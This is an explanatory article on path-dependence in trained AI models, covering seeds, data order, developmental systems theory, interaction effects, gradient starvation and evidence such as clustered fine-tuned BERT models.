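# Path-dependence in the development of learned AI systems

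## What path-dependence means and how a model is trained

Path-dependence is the degree to which a trained AI model depends on how its training went, beyond its architecture (the fixed layout of the network), its training objective and its set of training data. Two developers can use the same three and still get different models, because their networks started from different random numbers or were trained on the data in a different order. If the differences are trivial, a developer can predict what a model will be like from those three factors, and what testers learn about one model applies to others made the same way. If the differences are substantial, each model has to be studied separately, and its training history is part of what explains its behavior.

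Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to the truth, partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because they use "path-dependence" to mean several different things. Telling those meanings apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

### How a model is trained

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does with an input. Large language models have billions of weights, and training sets their values, not a programmer. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves.

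Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones. A language model's loss, for example, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight w with gradient g, the new value is w − ηg, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

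The next step takes a fresh batch and starts from the weights the last step produced. Since the gradient depends on the current weights, each step influences the ones after it, which is the basic reason to suspect that history matters. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, where the weights are a position on the map, the loss is the height of the ground, and training moves downhill. A large network's landscape has many low places, and a basin is a region from which further training leads to the same kind of solution.

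Before the first training step, the program sets the network's weights to random values, called the initialization. It also shuffles the training examples, which determines the data order. Both choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is called the random seed. A run is one complete training from the starting weights. To learn how much chance affects the result, researchers carry out several runs that differ only in their seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for instance, training adjusted a small set of weights added to an existing language model. A new seed changed the starting values of those added weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, settings and number of steps stayed the same.

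A developer can in principle repeat a training run exactly. In practice the same seed often gives different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them and different chips add in different orders. Engineers can remove this obstacle. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model of 1.6 billion weights whose training anyone can check by replaying any single step on ordinary hardware, which gives the same result to the last bit. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is also deterministic from end to end. Path-dependence is therefore a matter of sensitivity, not indeterminism, since a perfectly repeatable training process could still give a very different model for every seed.

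Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, uses general text and produces what developers call a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models were then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, such as mathematics and code, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to accustom them to long documents. Post-training of the "thinking" version began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. Next came preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces itself.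 For the larger model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Donaghy and colleagues released one for every 100 steps of pretraining. Researchers can return to an earlier checkpoint, change something and resume training, which lets them test the effects of a model's history by experiment.

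### Four things the word can mean

One possible meaning of path-dependence is that a model's final weights depend on its starting weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its loss has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and +1, with a ridge at 0. A run that starts just to the right of the ridge ends at +1, and one that starts just to the left ends at −1. Moving further downhill would not bring the two together. If the loss had only one valley, every run would end at the same weight, wherever it started.

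People also use "path-dependence" to mean sensitivity to small changes in the training recipe, such as a slightly different learning rate. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that altering one bit in the initial weights leads to vastly different final models. Training can amplify a small change in this way without doing harm, because two very different sets of weights can still produce much the same behaviour.

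The result of training can also depend on the order in which a model sees the same data. In an extreme case, described in *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), an independent researcher trained small networks on modular arithmetic (sums in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock) and varied only the order of the examples. With two orders that stayed the same on every pass through the data, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen sums, after 487 and 659 passes. With the usual reshuffling before every pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. The result shows how much order can matter when the same sequence repeats hundreds of times, but it is weaker evidence about large language models, which see most of their text only a few times.

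Finally, path-dependence can refer to the lasting effects of earlier training stages. Something a model learned in pretraining may or may not still show after post-training, and the question is how long the influence lasts. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, sort influences by their duration. The shortest come from the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight updates. Most optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, in which each gradient counts β times as much as the one after it. A gradient's influence on that average halves every log(0.5)/log(β) steps, or about seven steps for β = 0.9 and about 690 for β = 0.999. The data order has an effect over a whole pass through the data, and the checkpoint at which fine-tuning begins can affect the model for many thousands of steps.

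All of these influences can affect a training step only through the state that exists at that step. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that once the complete state of training is known, including the weights, the optimizer's averages and the position in the data, knowing the history does not improve a prediction of the next step. Two runs with different pasts but identical complete states would therefore continue identically. A model's past matters only to the extent that the present state still contains it.

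Writers on AI safety have drawn finer distinctions, but these four meanings cover most of the disagreement. A process can be path-dependent in one of these senses but not another, as an older analysis from the social sciences helps to show.

### Which events, and in what order

Economists and political scientists discussed path-dependence long before machine learning researchers did. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which gained an early lead over other layouts and kept it. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had become a fashionable way to say that history matters, and proposed definitions to distinguish the ways a process can depend on its past. In a path-dependent process, the next outcome can depend on the order of past events. If it depends only on which events occurred, not their order, Page calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path".

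The Pólya urn is his example of the latter. An urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After three maroon draws and one brown, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown, so the chance that the next ball is maroon is 2/3, whether the brown ball was drawn first or last. Those two sequences are also equally likely. Drawing maroon three times and then brown has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and drawing brown and then maroon three times has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20.

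Yet the early draws have large and permanent effects. The share of maroon balls can settle at any value, so two urns that start alike may end up at 80% and 37%. Wide variation between training runs likewise shows that something in their histories mattered, but not that the order of events did.

Everyone accepts that a model depends on which data it was trained on. The disputes are about whether it also depends on the order of that data and on its random starting weights. Dependence on order is what Page's stricter notion of path-dependence requires.

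Page also separates effects on the next outcome from effects on the long run. If each draw from the urn instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, every draw still alters the odds of the next one, but the proportions always return to half and half. Similarly, a checkpoint from the middle of training might show effects of its history that the finished model lacks. A theorem shows that a random process has the same long-run behaviour wherever it began if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules, and some route from every state to every other. Training does not fit these conditions well. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, they change the data between stages, and they stop after a limited number of steps. So the theorem does not guarantee that the effects of a model's history disappear, though they may.

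### An example with one weight

An example with a single weight w and two tasks shows how a system can lose all trace of its starting point and still depend on the order of its training. Task A has the loss w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and task B has the loss (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step on A moves the weight halfway to 0, and a step on B moves it halfway to 1.

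If the weight starts at 0.5, training on A and then B takes it to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Training on B and then A takes it to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Both orders contain the same two steps, but the final weights differ by 0.25.

Now repeat the cycle of A followed by B, once from a start of 0 and once from a start of 1.

| Completed A–B cycles | Weight, started at 0 | Weight, started at 1 | Gap |
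|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.016 |

Each cycle turns w into w/4 + 1/2, so the gap between the two runs shrinks fourfold. After ten cycles it is about one millionth of its original size. The order of the tasks still matters however long training continues, because the weight approaches 2/3 after each step on B and 1/3 after each step on A. This is close to what Page calls recent path-dependence, where only the latest part of the history matters.

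The size of the order effect depends on the learning rate η. The gap between A-then-B and B-then-A is η², which is 0.25 here and would be 0.01 at a rate of 0.1. LeDoux attributes order effects in real networks to the same cause. A step on one batch moves the weights, and because the loss landscape is curved, the gradient of the next batch is different at the new position. In the one-weight example, the effect disappears if the steps shrink towards zero slowly enough, and both orders then settle at 0.5, the best compromise between the tasks. This works because the loss has only one minimum. When there are many, an early step can move the weights towards a different minimum, and smaller steps later will not bring them back.

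A network trained on A and then B will differ from one trained on B and then A simply because each trained on something different last. Experimenters can mistake this difference for a lasting effect of the order. To tell the two apart, they have to give both networks the same further training and check whether the networks still differ.

### What it means for two models to agree

Whether any difference remains between two trained models depends on what one compares. The crudest comparison is the average score. Two models that each get 98 of 100 questions right have the same score, but if their mistakes fall on different questions, they give different answers to four of the 100. Comparing answers to individual inputs is therefore a stricter test. Two models that agree on every test question may still differ in their out-of-distribution behaviour, meaning how they behave on inputs unlike their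 training data.

The third comparison concerns how a network arrives at its answers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the methods, most of which compare the activity of neurons in two networks on the same inputs. Comparing neuron 1 in one network with neuron 1 in the other would be misleading because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so good measures ignore differences in numbering. Klabunde and colleagues also note that models with similar outputs may still work differently inside, whereas if two models give different outputs, their internal activity must differ somewhere, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

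An experiment in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) shows all three levels at once. Mutlu gave pairs of small networks identical starting weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned 5 to 9 first, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the networks came to match in average score, with at least 97% accuracy each and a gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3.1% of individual predictions. Their internal activity also differed, by 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In a longer experiment with five pairs, this difference was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of common training.

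The internal difference barely affected what the networks could tell apart. Mutlu trained simple new classifiers on each network's internal activity, with 500 examples per digit, and accuracy was practically equal for the two histories. The study is one author's preprint on very small networks, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a language model. The score alone also cannot separate the effect of task order from that of any small disturbance early in training. Separating them would require additional pairs of networks whose histories differ only in some trivial way.

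## Developmental systems theory and trained models

Supporters of developmental systems theory (DST) hold that genes, cells and surroundings build an organism together, one stage at a time, and that none of them contains a plan of the result. They consider it a mistake to ask, as biologists long have, how much of an organism comes from its genes and how much from its surroundings. If the same is true of AI, a model's abilities come from the interaction between its weights and its data throughout training, and there may be no answer to how much each contributed.

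### The theory in biology

The theory grew out of research on animal behaviour. Griffiths and Hochman (2015), in *Developmental Systems Theory*, trace it partly to the psychologist Daniel Lehrman, who in 1953 attacked the division of behaviour into innate and acquired. The psychologist Susan Oyama later attacked the idea that genes contain a program for building the body. *The Ontogeny of Information* (Oyama 2000, first published in 1985) argues that the effect of any developmental "information" depends on the organism's current state and on what else could happen next. Griffiths, a philosopher, and the psychologist Russell Gray extended her ideas to evolution in 1994. Oyama, Griffiths and Gray then edited *Cycles of Contingency* (2001), a collection that treats development as repeated interaction among many resources, with no single one in control.

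The sexual development of male rats depends partly on their mother, who licks the genital area of male and female pups differently because their urine differs. The urine differs because the pups' bodies have already begun to develop as male or female. The pups' earlier development therefore changes their environment, which changes their later development. As Lehrman put it, "the organism is different at each stage of its development". DST's supporters call this construction, because each stage produces the parts that interact at the next. They also expect the same cause to have different effects depending on the organism's state at the time.

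On this view, organisms inherit the contents of the egg cell as well as genes, and many species also inherit a nest, parental care and a suitable temperature. Griffiths and Gray, in *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, count all of these as parts of the system that evolves. Griffiths and Hochman include only resources that the life cycle needs in every generation. For example, vitamin C in the environment is part of the developmental system of humans and other primates because they have to get it from food, but it is not part of the system for mammals that make their own, as nearly all do.

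The theory's most disputed claim is that genes have no privileged role. According to the "parity thesis", if a role is said to belong to genes alone and to make everything else secondary, closer study will show that other factors can play it too. For example, DNA determines the order of a protein's building blocks, but environmental signals can also change that order by altering how the cell edits its working copy of the gene.

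Another argument for giving genes a special role in development is that they carry information. In the mathematical sense, one thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted that a baby's diet meets this definition just as a gene does, since a malnourished baby will be underweight. He proposed that genes are special because natural selection favored them for their effects, which gives them something like a meaning. Griffiths and Hochman reply that natural selection also shaped other contents of the egg, such as the chemical gradients that determine which end of the embryo becomes the front.

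The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks supporters of DST go too far in suggesting that all causes are on a par. He thinks they should instead say what makes genes special and then show that several other factors share that property. Supporters answer that by parity they meant only that nobody should dismiss a cause before studying it, not that all causes are equally important. The psychologist John Tooby and colleagues object that the theory makes no specific predictions. Griffiths and Hochman largely concede this and describe DST as a framework for research. This limits its use for AI, because it can suggest which experiments to run but few results would count against it.

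Genetic determinism keeps coming back, even though every biologist agrees that genes and environment interact. Oyama often heard that this agreement left DST with no opponents. According to *Fearless Vampire Conservator*, an essay on genetic determinism, she compared arguing against the doctrine to battling the undead. Griffiths and Hochman explain that it returns because people admit that every trait needs both genes and an environment, then go on sorting traits into nature and nurture as before.

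The philosopher William Wimsatt added an account of why some features of an organism are harder to change than others. He calls a feature generatively entrenched to the degree that later features depend on it. Suppose development has ten steps, each building on all the earlier ones, and changing a step gives every later step a 10% chance of failing. Changing the ninth step leaves the rest of development intact 90% of the time, but changing the first does so only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Evolution therefore tends to preserve early steps, whether they come from genes or from the environment.

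### Training as construction

A network with only two weights can illustrate construction. If the weights are a and b, the output is ab, and the desired output is 1, then the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. The gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. The training example's effect on each weight therefore depends on the current value of the other.

If a starts at 0 and b at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises a to 0.05. It doesn't change b, because b's gradient is multiplied by a, which is zero. The second step also changes b, by about 0.005, because the first step made a nonzero. If b had started at −0.5, the same training example would have lowered a to −0.05.

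With enough steps, however, both versions of this network reach an output of 1. Their weights have opposite signs, but they behave identically. This is an important limit on what DST can establish about trained models, because even when every step of training depends on the state of the network, as the theory's supporters would expect, the finished networks can still behave the same way.

In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, the neuroscientists Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) call a learning system "nonstationary" if its basic mechanisms change substantially as it learns, so that learning alters what it can learn next. Their example is the brain's cortex, where they argue that experience guides the growth of new structure. Part of their evidence comes from two neighbouring groups of cells in the visual cortex, whose connections reach the same stages of growth almost four weeks apart.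 The two groups receive different kinds of visual signal, and when experimenters reduced that difference, the timing of their development became more similar.

Most artificial networks are nonstationary only in a weaker sense. As their weights change, so does the effect of each new example, but the number of weights, the layout of connections and the update rule usually stay fixed. Quartz and Sejnowski wanted to refute the assumption that one can deduce from a fixed architecture what a system can learn. That assumption is partly right for a standard network. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute, but not which of them training will reach from a given set of weights.

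Reinforcement learning is closer to the case of the rats, because the model helps produce its own training data. If the training program samples eight answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones, a model that solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance. A modest lead at the start of this stage can therefore grow, although developers can reduce the effect by sampling more answers or starting with easier problems. Ordinary pretraining lacks this feedback, because the text is the same whatever the model predicts.

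Trained models also have something like extended inheritance. A new model may start from the weights of an older one, learn from text that older models wrote, or receive rewards from a model trained to judge answers. None of this appears in a description of the new model's architecture.

Developers might still say that the data plays the role of the genes, because a model's knowledge comes from it. Supporters of DST would reply that when the data is constant and the seed varies, the seed carries information about the outcome. That is correct, but the two causes can differ greatly in how precisely they control the outcome. *Developmental Synergistic Information* (Rama, 2026) illustrates this with a radio's tuning dial and its on/off switch. Both are causes of what a listener hears, but only the dial selects the station. Training data works like the dial for factual knowledge. If developers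 change a date throughout the text, the model will tend to give the new date, and no choice of seed would reliably have the same effect. The seed might matter more for traits that the data doesn't determine, such as how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

Wimsatt's idea is harder to apply. If a language model learns early to recognise where words begin, what it learns later may come to rely on that ability, and changing the ability alone would raise the loss. But gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so it can change an early ability together with whatever depends on it, which a single mutation rarely does. Networks also lose old skills easily. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation...*, describe how performance on one task collapses when a network trains only on another, since nothing in the new objective protects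 the old skill. This is evidence against strong entrenchment of whole skills, although much of the underlying mechanism could remain after the score drops.

### Two initializations and two data orders

The claim that causes act jointly has a precise statistical counterpart called interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Suppose a researcher trains four models, one for each combination of two initializations and two data orders, and gets these scores, which are invented to show an extreme case.

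| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Initialization B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Analysis of variance is the standard method for dividing up such differences. It treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the average effect of the initialization, the average effect of the data order, the interaction between the two, and any unexplained remainder. Here both initializations average 70, and so do both orders, so neither factor has an average effect. The score of 80 for initialization A with order 1 is 70 + 0 + 0 + 10. All the variation comes from the interaction, so which initialization is better depends on the data order.

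Rama expresses the same pattern in units of information. If the four combinations are equally likely, the score is 80 or 60 with equal probability, an uncertainty of one bit. Learning only the initialization or only the order removes none of that uncertainty, while learning both removes all of it. Rama, who wants to make Oyama's idea mathematically exact, calls information that exists only in the combination "synergistic". His example, taken from Anastassiou (2007), is a hypothetical cancer that develops when exactly one of two genes is active. Scientists who studied each gene separately would find no connection between it and the disease.

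Researchers could easily miss an interaction like this in AI because they often use one seed to set both factors. If seed 1 gave initialization A with order 1, and seed 2 gave initialization B with order 2, both models would score 80, and the researchers would conclude that the seed made no difference.

The choice of runs can also mislead because an analysis of variance describes only the particular mix of cases measured. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, published in 1974 and reprinted as Lewontin (2006). In the example above, suppose that 90% of runs used order 1. Initialization A would then average 78 and B would average 62. The analysis would attribute 64% of the variance to the initialization and 36% to the interaction, even though nothing about how training works had changed.

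Lewontin adds that removing one source of variation can increase the total. Suppose initialization A scores 70 with either order, while B scores 90 with one order and 50 with the other. The variance of the four scores is 200. A developer who always used B, hoping to make training more predictable, would raise the variance to 400.

Biologists studying humans can rarely fill in such a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the experiment they would need, which is to clone two students of different heights and raise each clone in the other student's environment. If each clone grew as tall as the student it was cloned from, genes caused the difference, and if it grew as tall as the other student, the environment did. Both would probably matter. Nobody can do this with people, though botanists can do something similar with plants.

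Machine learning researchers routinely test how initialization and data order interact by setting a separate seed for each and training a model with every combination of seeds. If training is fully repeatable, each combination needs only one run, so four runs are enough to measure exactly how two initializations interact with two data orders. Those results reveal little about other seeds, so researchers have to cross many initializations with many data orders to estimate how large interactions usually are. They have done this when fine-tuning small language models, but it is much harder for large-scale pretraining. Bringing four models like the larger Olmo 3 to the start of post-training, one after another on the same machines, would take about half a year.

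### How large are the interactions?

The invented scores show that interaction could account for everything, but not that it does, and critics of DST have pressed this point. The philosopher Sesardic argues in *Heritability and Causality* (2022, first published in 1993) that critics of genetic explanations have greatly exaggerated the difficulties that interaction creates. In later work he insisted that the size of an interaction is an empirical matter. A complicated process can contain causes that have much the same effect almost everywhere. Lung cancer has a complicated set of causes, but smoking still makes it more likely. When biologists put a gene for a bacterial toxin into crop plants, caterpillars that ate the plants died. In AI, more training data might improve a model with nearly every seed.

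Supporters of DST can reply that "interaction" has two meanings. Gry Oftedal distinguishes a loose sense, in which both genes and environment contribute to a trait, from the strict statistical one. Tabery (2007) similarly separates research on how a trait develops in an individual from research on why individuals differ. Suppose the four models had scored 80, 70, 70 and 60, so that a better initialization added 10 points and a better order added another 10. There would be no statistical interaction, but the initialization would still not have produced its share of the score independently, because an untrained network would score only at chance.

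This reply preserves DST as an account of how abilities arise, but it concedes most of what matters for prediction. If effects add, a developer can choose the best initialization and the best data order separately and predict the combination's score. Lewontin's argument gives supporters of DST a better answer. A finding that effects add holds for the range of conditions researchers tested and may fail outside it. Researchers who measured small interactions in small networks would have to check again in large ones.

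Whether initialization and data order interact can also depend on the scale of measurement. If four models have error rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%, the two factors interact when error is measured in percentage points, because the worse data order adds 10 points with one initialization and 20 with the other. They don't interact on a logarithmic scale, because the worse order doubles the error both times. In the 80/60/60/80 pattern, the initialization that is better with one data order is worse with the other, and no rescaling that preserves the ranking of the scores can remove that reversal. Such reversals are therefore the clearest evidence that initialization and data order act jointly.

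### Where models differ from organisms

Unlike the development of an embryo, training has a single objective that people choose. Every weight update comes from the same loss, which is computed by a program outside the network. This weakens the idea of distributed control. A developer can redirect the whole process at once by changing the objective. Still, the objective does not fully specify the finished model, since many settings of the weights may satisfy it equally well.

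Models can also be copied exactly. Millions of users may talk to copies that share one set of weights and therefore one training history, whereas even identical twins begin to develop differently before birth. Copying also lets researchers train one checkpoint in two different ways and compare the results, which biologists cannot do with an animal halfway through its development.

Finally, models do not reproduce. Griffiths and Hochman define a developmental system as everything an organism needs to reproduce its life cycle, and they used that definition to decide whether vitamin C belonged to the system. The definition can't be applied to models, so there is no equally principled way to decide whether a model's developmental system includes the chips it trained on, the people who rated its answers or the company that paid for it. Researchers have to choose which factors to study based on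 their question.

Erden and Faltings, of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, propose making AI more like a developing organism, drawing on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in development produce new forms. They compare current machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the standard twentieth-century theory of evolution, which explains adaptation by gradual changes in how common each gene is and leaves out how bodies grow. Training likewise makes many small adjustments that reduce the average error over a dataset, and in their view it does not build any clear internal structure. They think this is why networks lose old skills during new training and why it is hard to understand what networks have learned.

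Erden and Faltings base their remedy on three mechanisms from biology. Regulatory connections let one part of a system switch another on or off. Somatic variation and selection means that a growing body produces many variants, such as connections between nerve cells, and keeps the ones that work. Weak linkage means that parts affect each other through simple signals, so one can change without a redesign of the rest. They present two learning systems built on these principles and claim that the systems overcome several major limitations of current methods. That would be evidence about new designs, but it wouldn't show how much history matters in the networks that companies train today. Their diagnosis also makes it harder to apply DST directly to those networks, because if current training lacks an embryo's organised growth, findings about embryos are a poor guide to its results.

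## The case that training history shapes the result

A more direct argument for path-dependence is that each step of gradient descent depends on the current weights, so what a network learns first affects what is useful to learn next. If two runs learn different things early on, the difference may last to the end.

Hebbar and Hubinger set out this view in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), published on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish their work. They wanted to encourage experiments and were mostly agnostic about whether the view is true.

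### Eight properties

Hebbar and Hubinger divide path-dependence into eight properties that researchers could test separately. One, variance across runs, is how much models trained with different seeds differ in behaviour and internal workings. Another, sensitivity to setup, is how much a model changes when the training recipe changes slightly, for example when two companies follow the same broad approach but differ in the details.

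If models differ, they may be spread along a spectrum or fall into a few distinct clusters. For example, there would be two clusters if every model answered either "yes" to all five of a set of related reasoning questions or "no" to all five. Clusters are stable if a model enters one early in training and stays there. Further training would then undo a small change to the weights, while a large enough change would move the model to another cluster permanently.

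Three more properties concern a single training run. The first is whether a researcher can stop halfway and predict how the finished model will turn out. The second is whether a few special examples or a little human feedback near the start will change the finished model. The third is how far circuits, which are groups of neurons that do a particular job, survive from early in training to the end.

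The final property concerns inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A bias has a closed form if a fixed rule, such as "the solution with fewer connections is more likely", can compare two finished solutions directly. Under strong path-dependence, no such rule exists, and a researcher would have to work out what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then what it learns next given that, and so on to the end.

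Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together, but say they have no proof. Two of them do go together in the Pólya urn. Different urns end up with very different proportions, and an urn's state partway through is a good guide to its result. For example, an urn that holds 80 maroon balls and 20 brown ones will very probably settle close to 80% maroon. Training may not follow that pattern. Hubinger (2022) accepts in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk on the same subject, that a model could be predictable both from its own checkpoints and from other runs.

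In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, the researcher Neel Nanda gave an example that seems to separate two of the properties. Induction heads are circuits that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form suddenly, at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which counts against path-dependence. But Nanda had also noticed, informally, that the timing was very sensitive to how the network encodes the positions of words.

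### Why early learning might last

Suppose a network has to separate blue figures of one shape from red figures of another, so that either colour or shape is enough. It computes a score s = ac + bh, where c and h are the colour and shape signals and a and b are their weights, and gives the right answer a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The usual loss, −log p, has a gradient of −(1 − p)h for the shape weight, so how much the network learns about shape depends on how unsure it still is of the right answer.

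At the start, p is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.5 times the shape signal. If the network learns colour first and p rises to 0.99, the gradient falls to 0.01 times the shape signal, so the network would need about 50 steps to learn as much about shape as it could have learned in one step at the start.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, found that frequent features can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. They named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line possible, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training,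 a different optimizer and several standard techniques against overfitting didn't change this result, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it stopped the network from becoming so confident that the gradient faded.

Gradient starvation explains how a feature's early lead can last, but it doesn't by itself make runs differ. Hubinger describes an experiment in which every run ended the same way, with the networks always sorting by colour when experimenters swapped the colours of the two shapes. The main theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues doesn't show runs differing either. It concerns a simplified network whose loss has a single minimum, where the stronger feature suppresses the weaker one whatever the starting weights.

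Training history can decide the outcome only if features compete closely enough that a different seed or a change in the training recipe alters which one prevails. There is some evidence that recipes can do this. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between features as established and finds that some of its effects depend on the optimizer. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which presenting examples in order of difficulty changed how fast image classifiers learned and how well they handled new images.

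Varied data also weakens the effect. Suppose 2% of the figures are grey, so that only shape identifies them, and the network still has p = 0.5 on them. They contribute 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the average gradient for shape, slightly more than the other 98% (0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098). Starvation is most severe when the early feature works on almost every training example, so developers who know which shortcut to expect can reduce starvation by adding examples on which the shortcut fails.

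Hebbar and Hubinger also mention abilities made of several parts that are useless alone. Suppose a network's output is the product of five weights, the target is 1, and each weight starts at 0.1. With the squared loss used earlier for two weights, the gradient for each weight has a magnitude of about 0.0001, because it is scaled by the product of the other four. If the output were the product of only two weights, the gradient would be about 0.1, roughly a thousand times larger. A network that could solve the task either way would almost certainly find the two-part solution first, which would leave little pressure to build the five-part one.

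If the network had already learned three of the five parts for some other purpose, those weights would be at 1. The gradient for the remaining two would then be about 0.1, and the five-part solution would be as easy to reach as its rival. Earlier learning could thus determine which complicated abilities a model acquires. Hubinger therefore argues that if path-dependence is high, we should estimate how likely a type of model is to emerge by asking how many steps lead to it and how much each step improves performance.

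The decisive period may come later than the start of training. In LeDoux's experiments on modular arithmetic, the structure of the eventual solution was visible within 30 passes through the data, but those networks had only one thing to learn. LeDoux expects each feature of a larger model to have its own critical period while it is forming, when the order of the data can determine which basin the network enters. If so, checking whether anyone had manipulated the data order would require inspecting the whole run.

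### Separate clusters in fine-tuned models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that distinct clusters exist. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the initial weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

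A model can often succeed at this task by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by whether the loss rises along a straight line between their weights, and found two clusters, the smaller of which had 12 models.

| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
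|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The clusters' accuracy differed by only half a percentage point on ordinary questions, but the larger cluster was right three times as often on the harder pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models in the larger cluster were somewhat sensitive to sentence structure, while the other 12 treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Even the larger cluster was usually wrong on these pairs, so both clusters relied strongly on the shortcut, and the smaller one relied on it more.

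They also followed models through fine-tuning on another task, which was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the middle of a cluster moved further into it, while some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. This supports the claims that clusters are stable and that a checkpoint can predict the finished model. On this task, however, the clusters behaved similarly, with average scores of 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1 on specially reworded questions.

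Whether clusters appeared also depended on how the model was trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters when fine-tuned on the sentence task. BERT also showed no clear clusters, apart from a slight outlier, when the final layer was trained first and the rest of the network afterwards. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters may be a sign that a model would benefit from more pretraining. If they are right, today's language models may show the effect less, because developers pretrain them on far more text.

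### Rare outcomes and simple nudges

Even if a thousand runs with different seeds all end the same way, training history may still matter. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued that the ease of replicating results was already strong evidence against path-dependence in most current architectures. Another replied that almost every random start could lead to one outcome while a simple nudge led to another.

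The second commenter described a small network, 500 neurons wide, that learned to separate two groups of points. A penalty on the size of its weights during training changed the boundary it drew between the groups. When the penalty applied for only about the first 100 steps, its effect on the boundary lasted at least 5,000 steps. This was an informal demonstration on toy data, but the reasoning behind it applies more generally.

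Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to a certain outcome. No developer would see that outcome by chance. Yet selecting it takes only about 50 bits, since each bit halves the number of possibilities and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. A change to the training procedure can easily supply those 50 bits because, unlike a new random start, it pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

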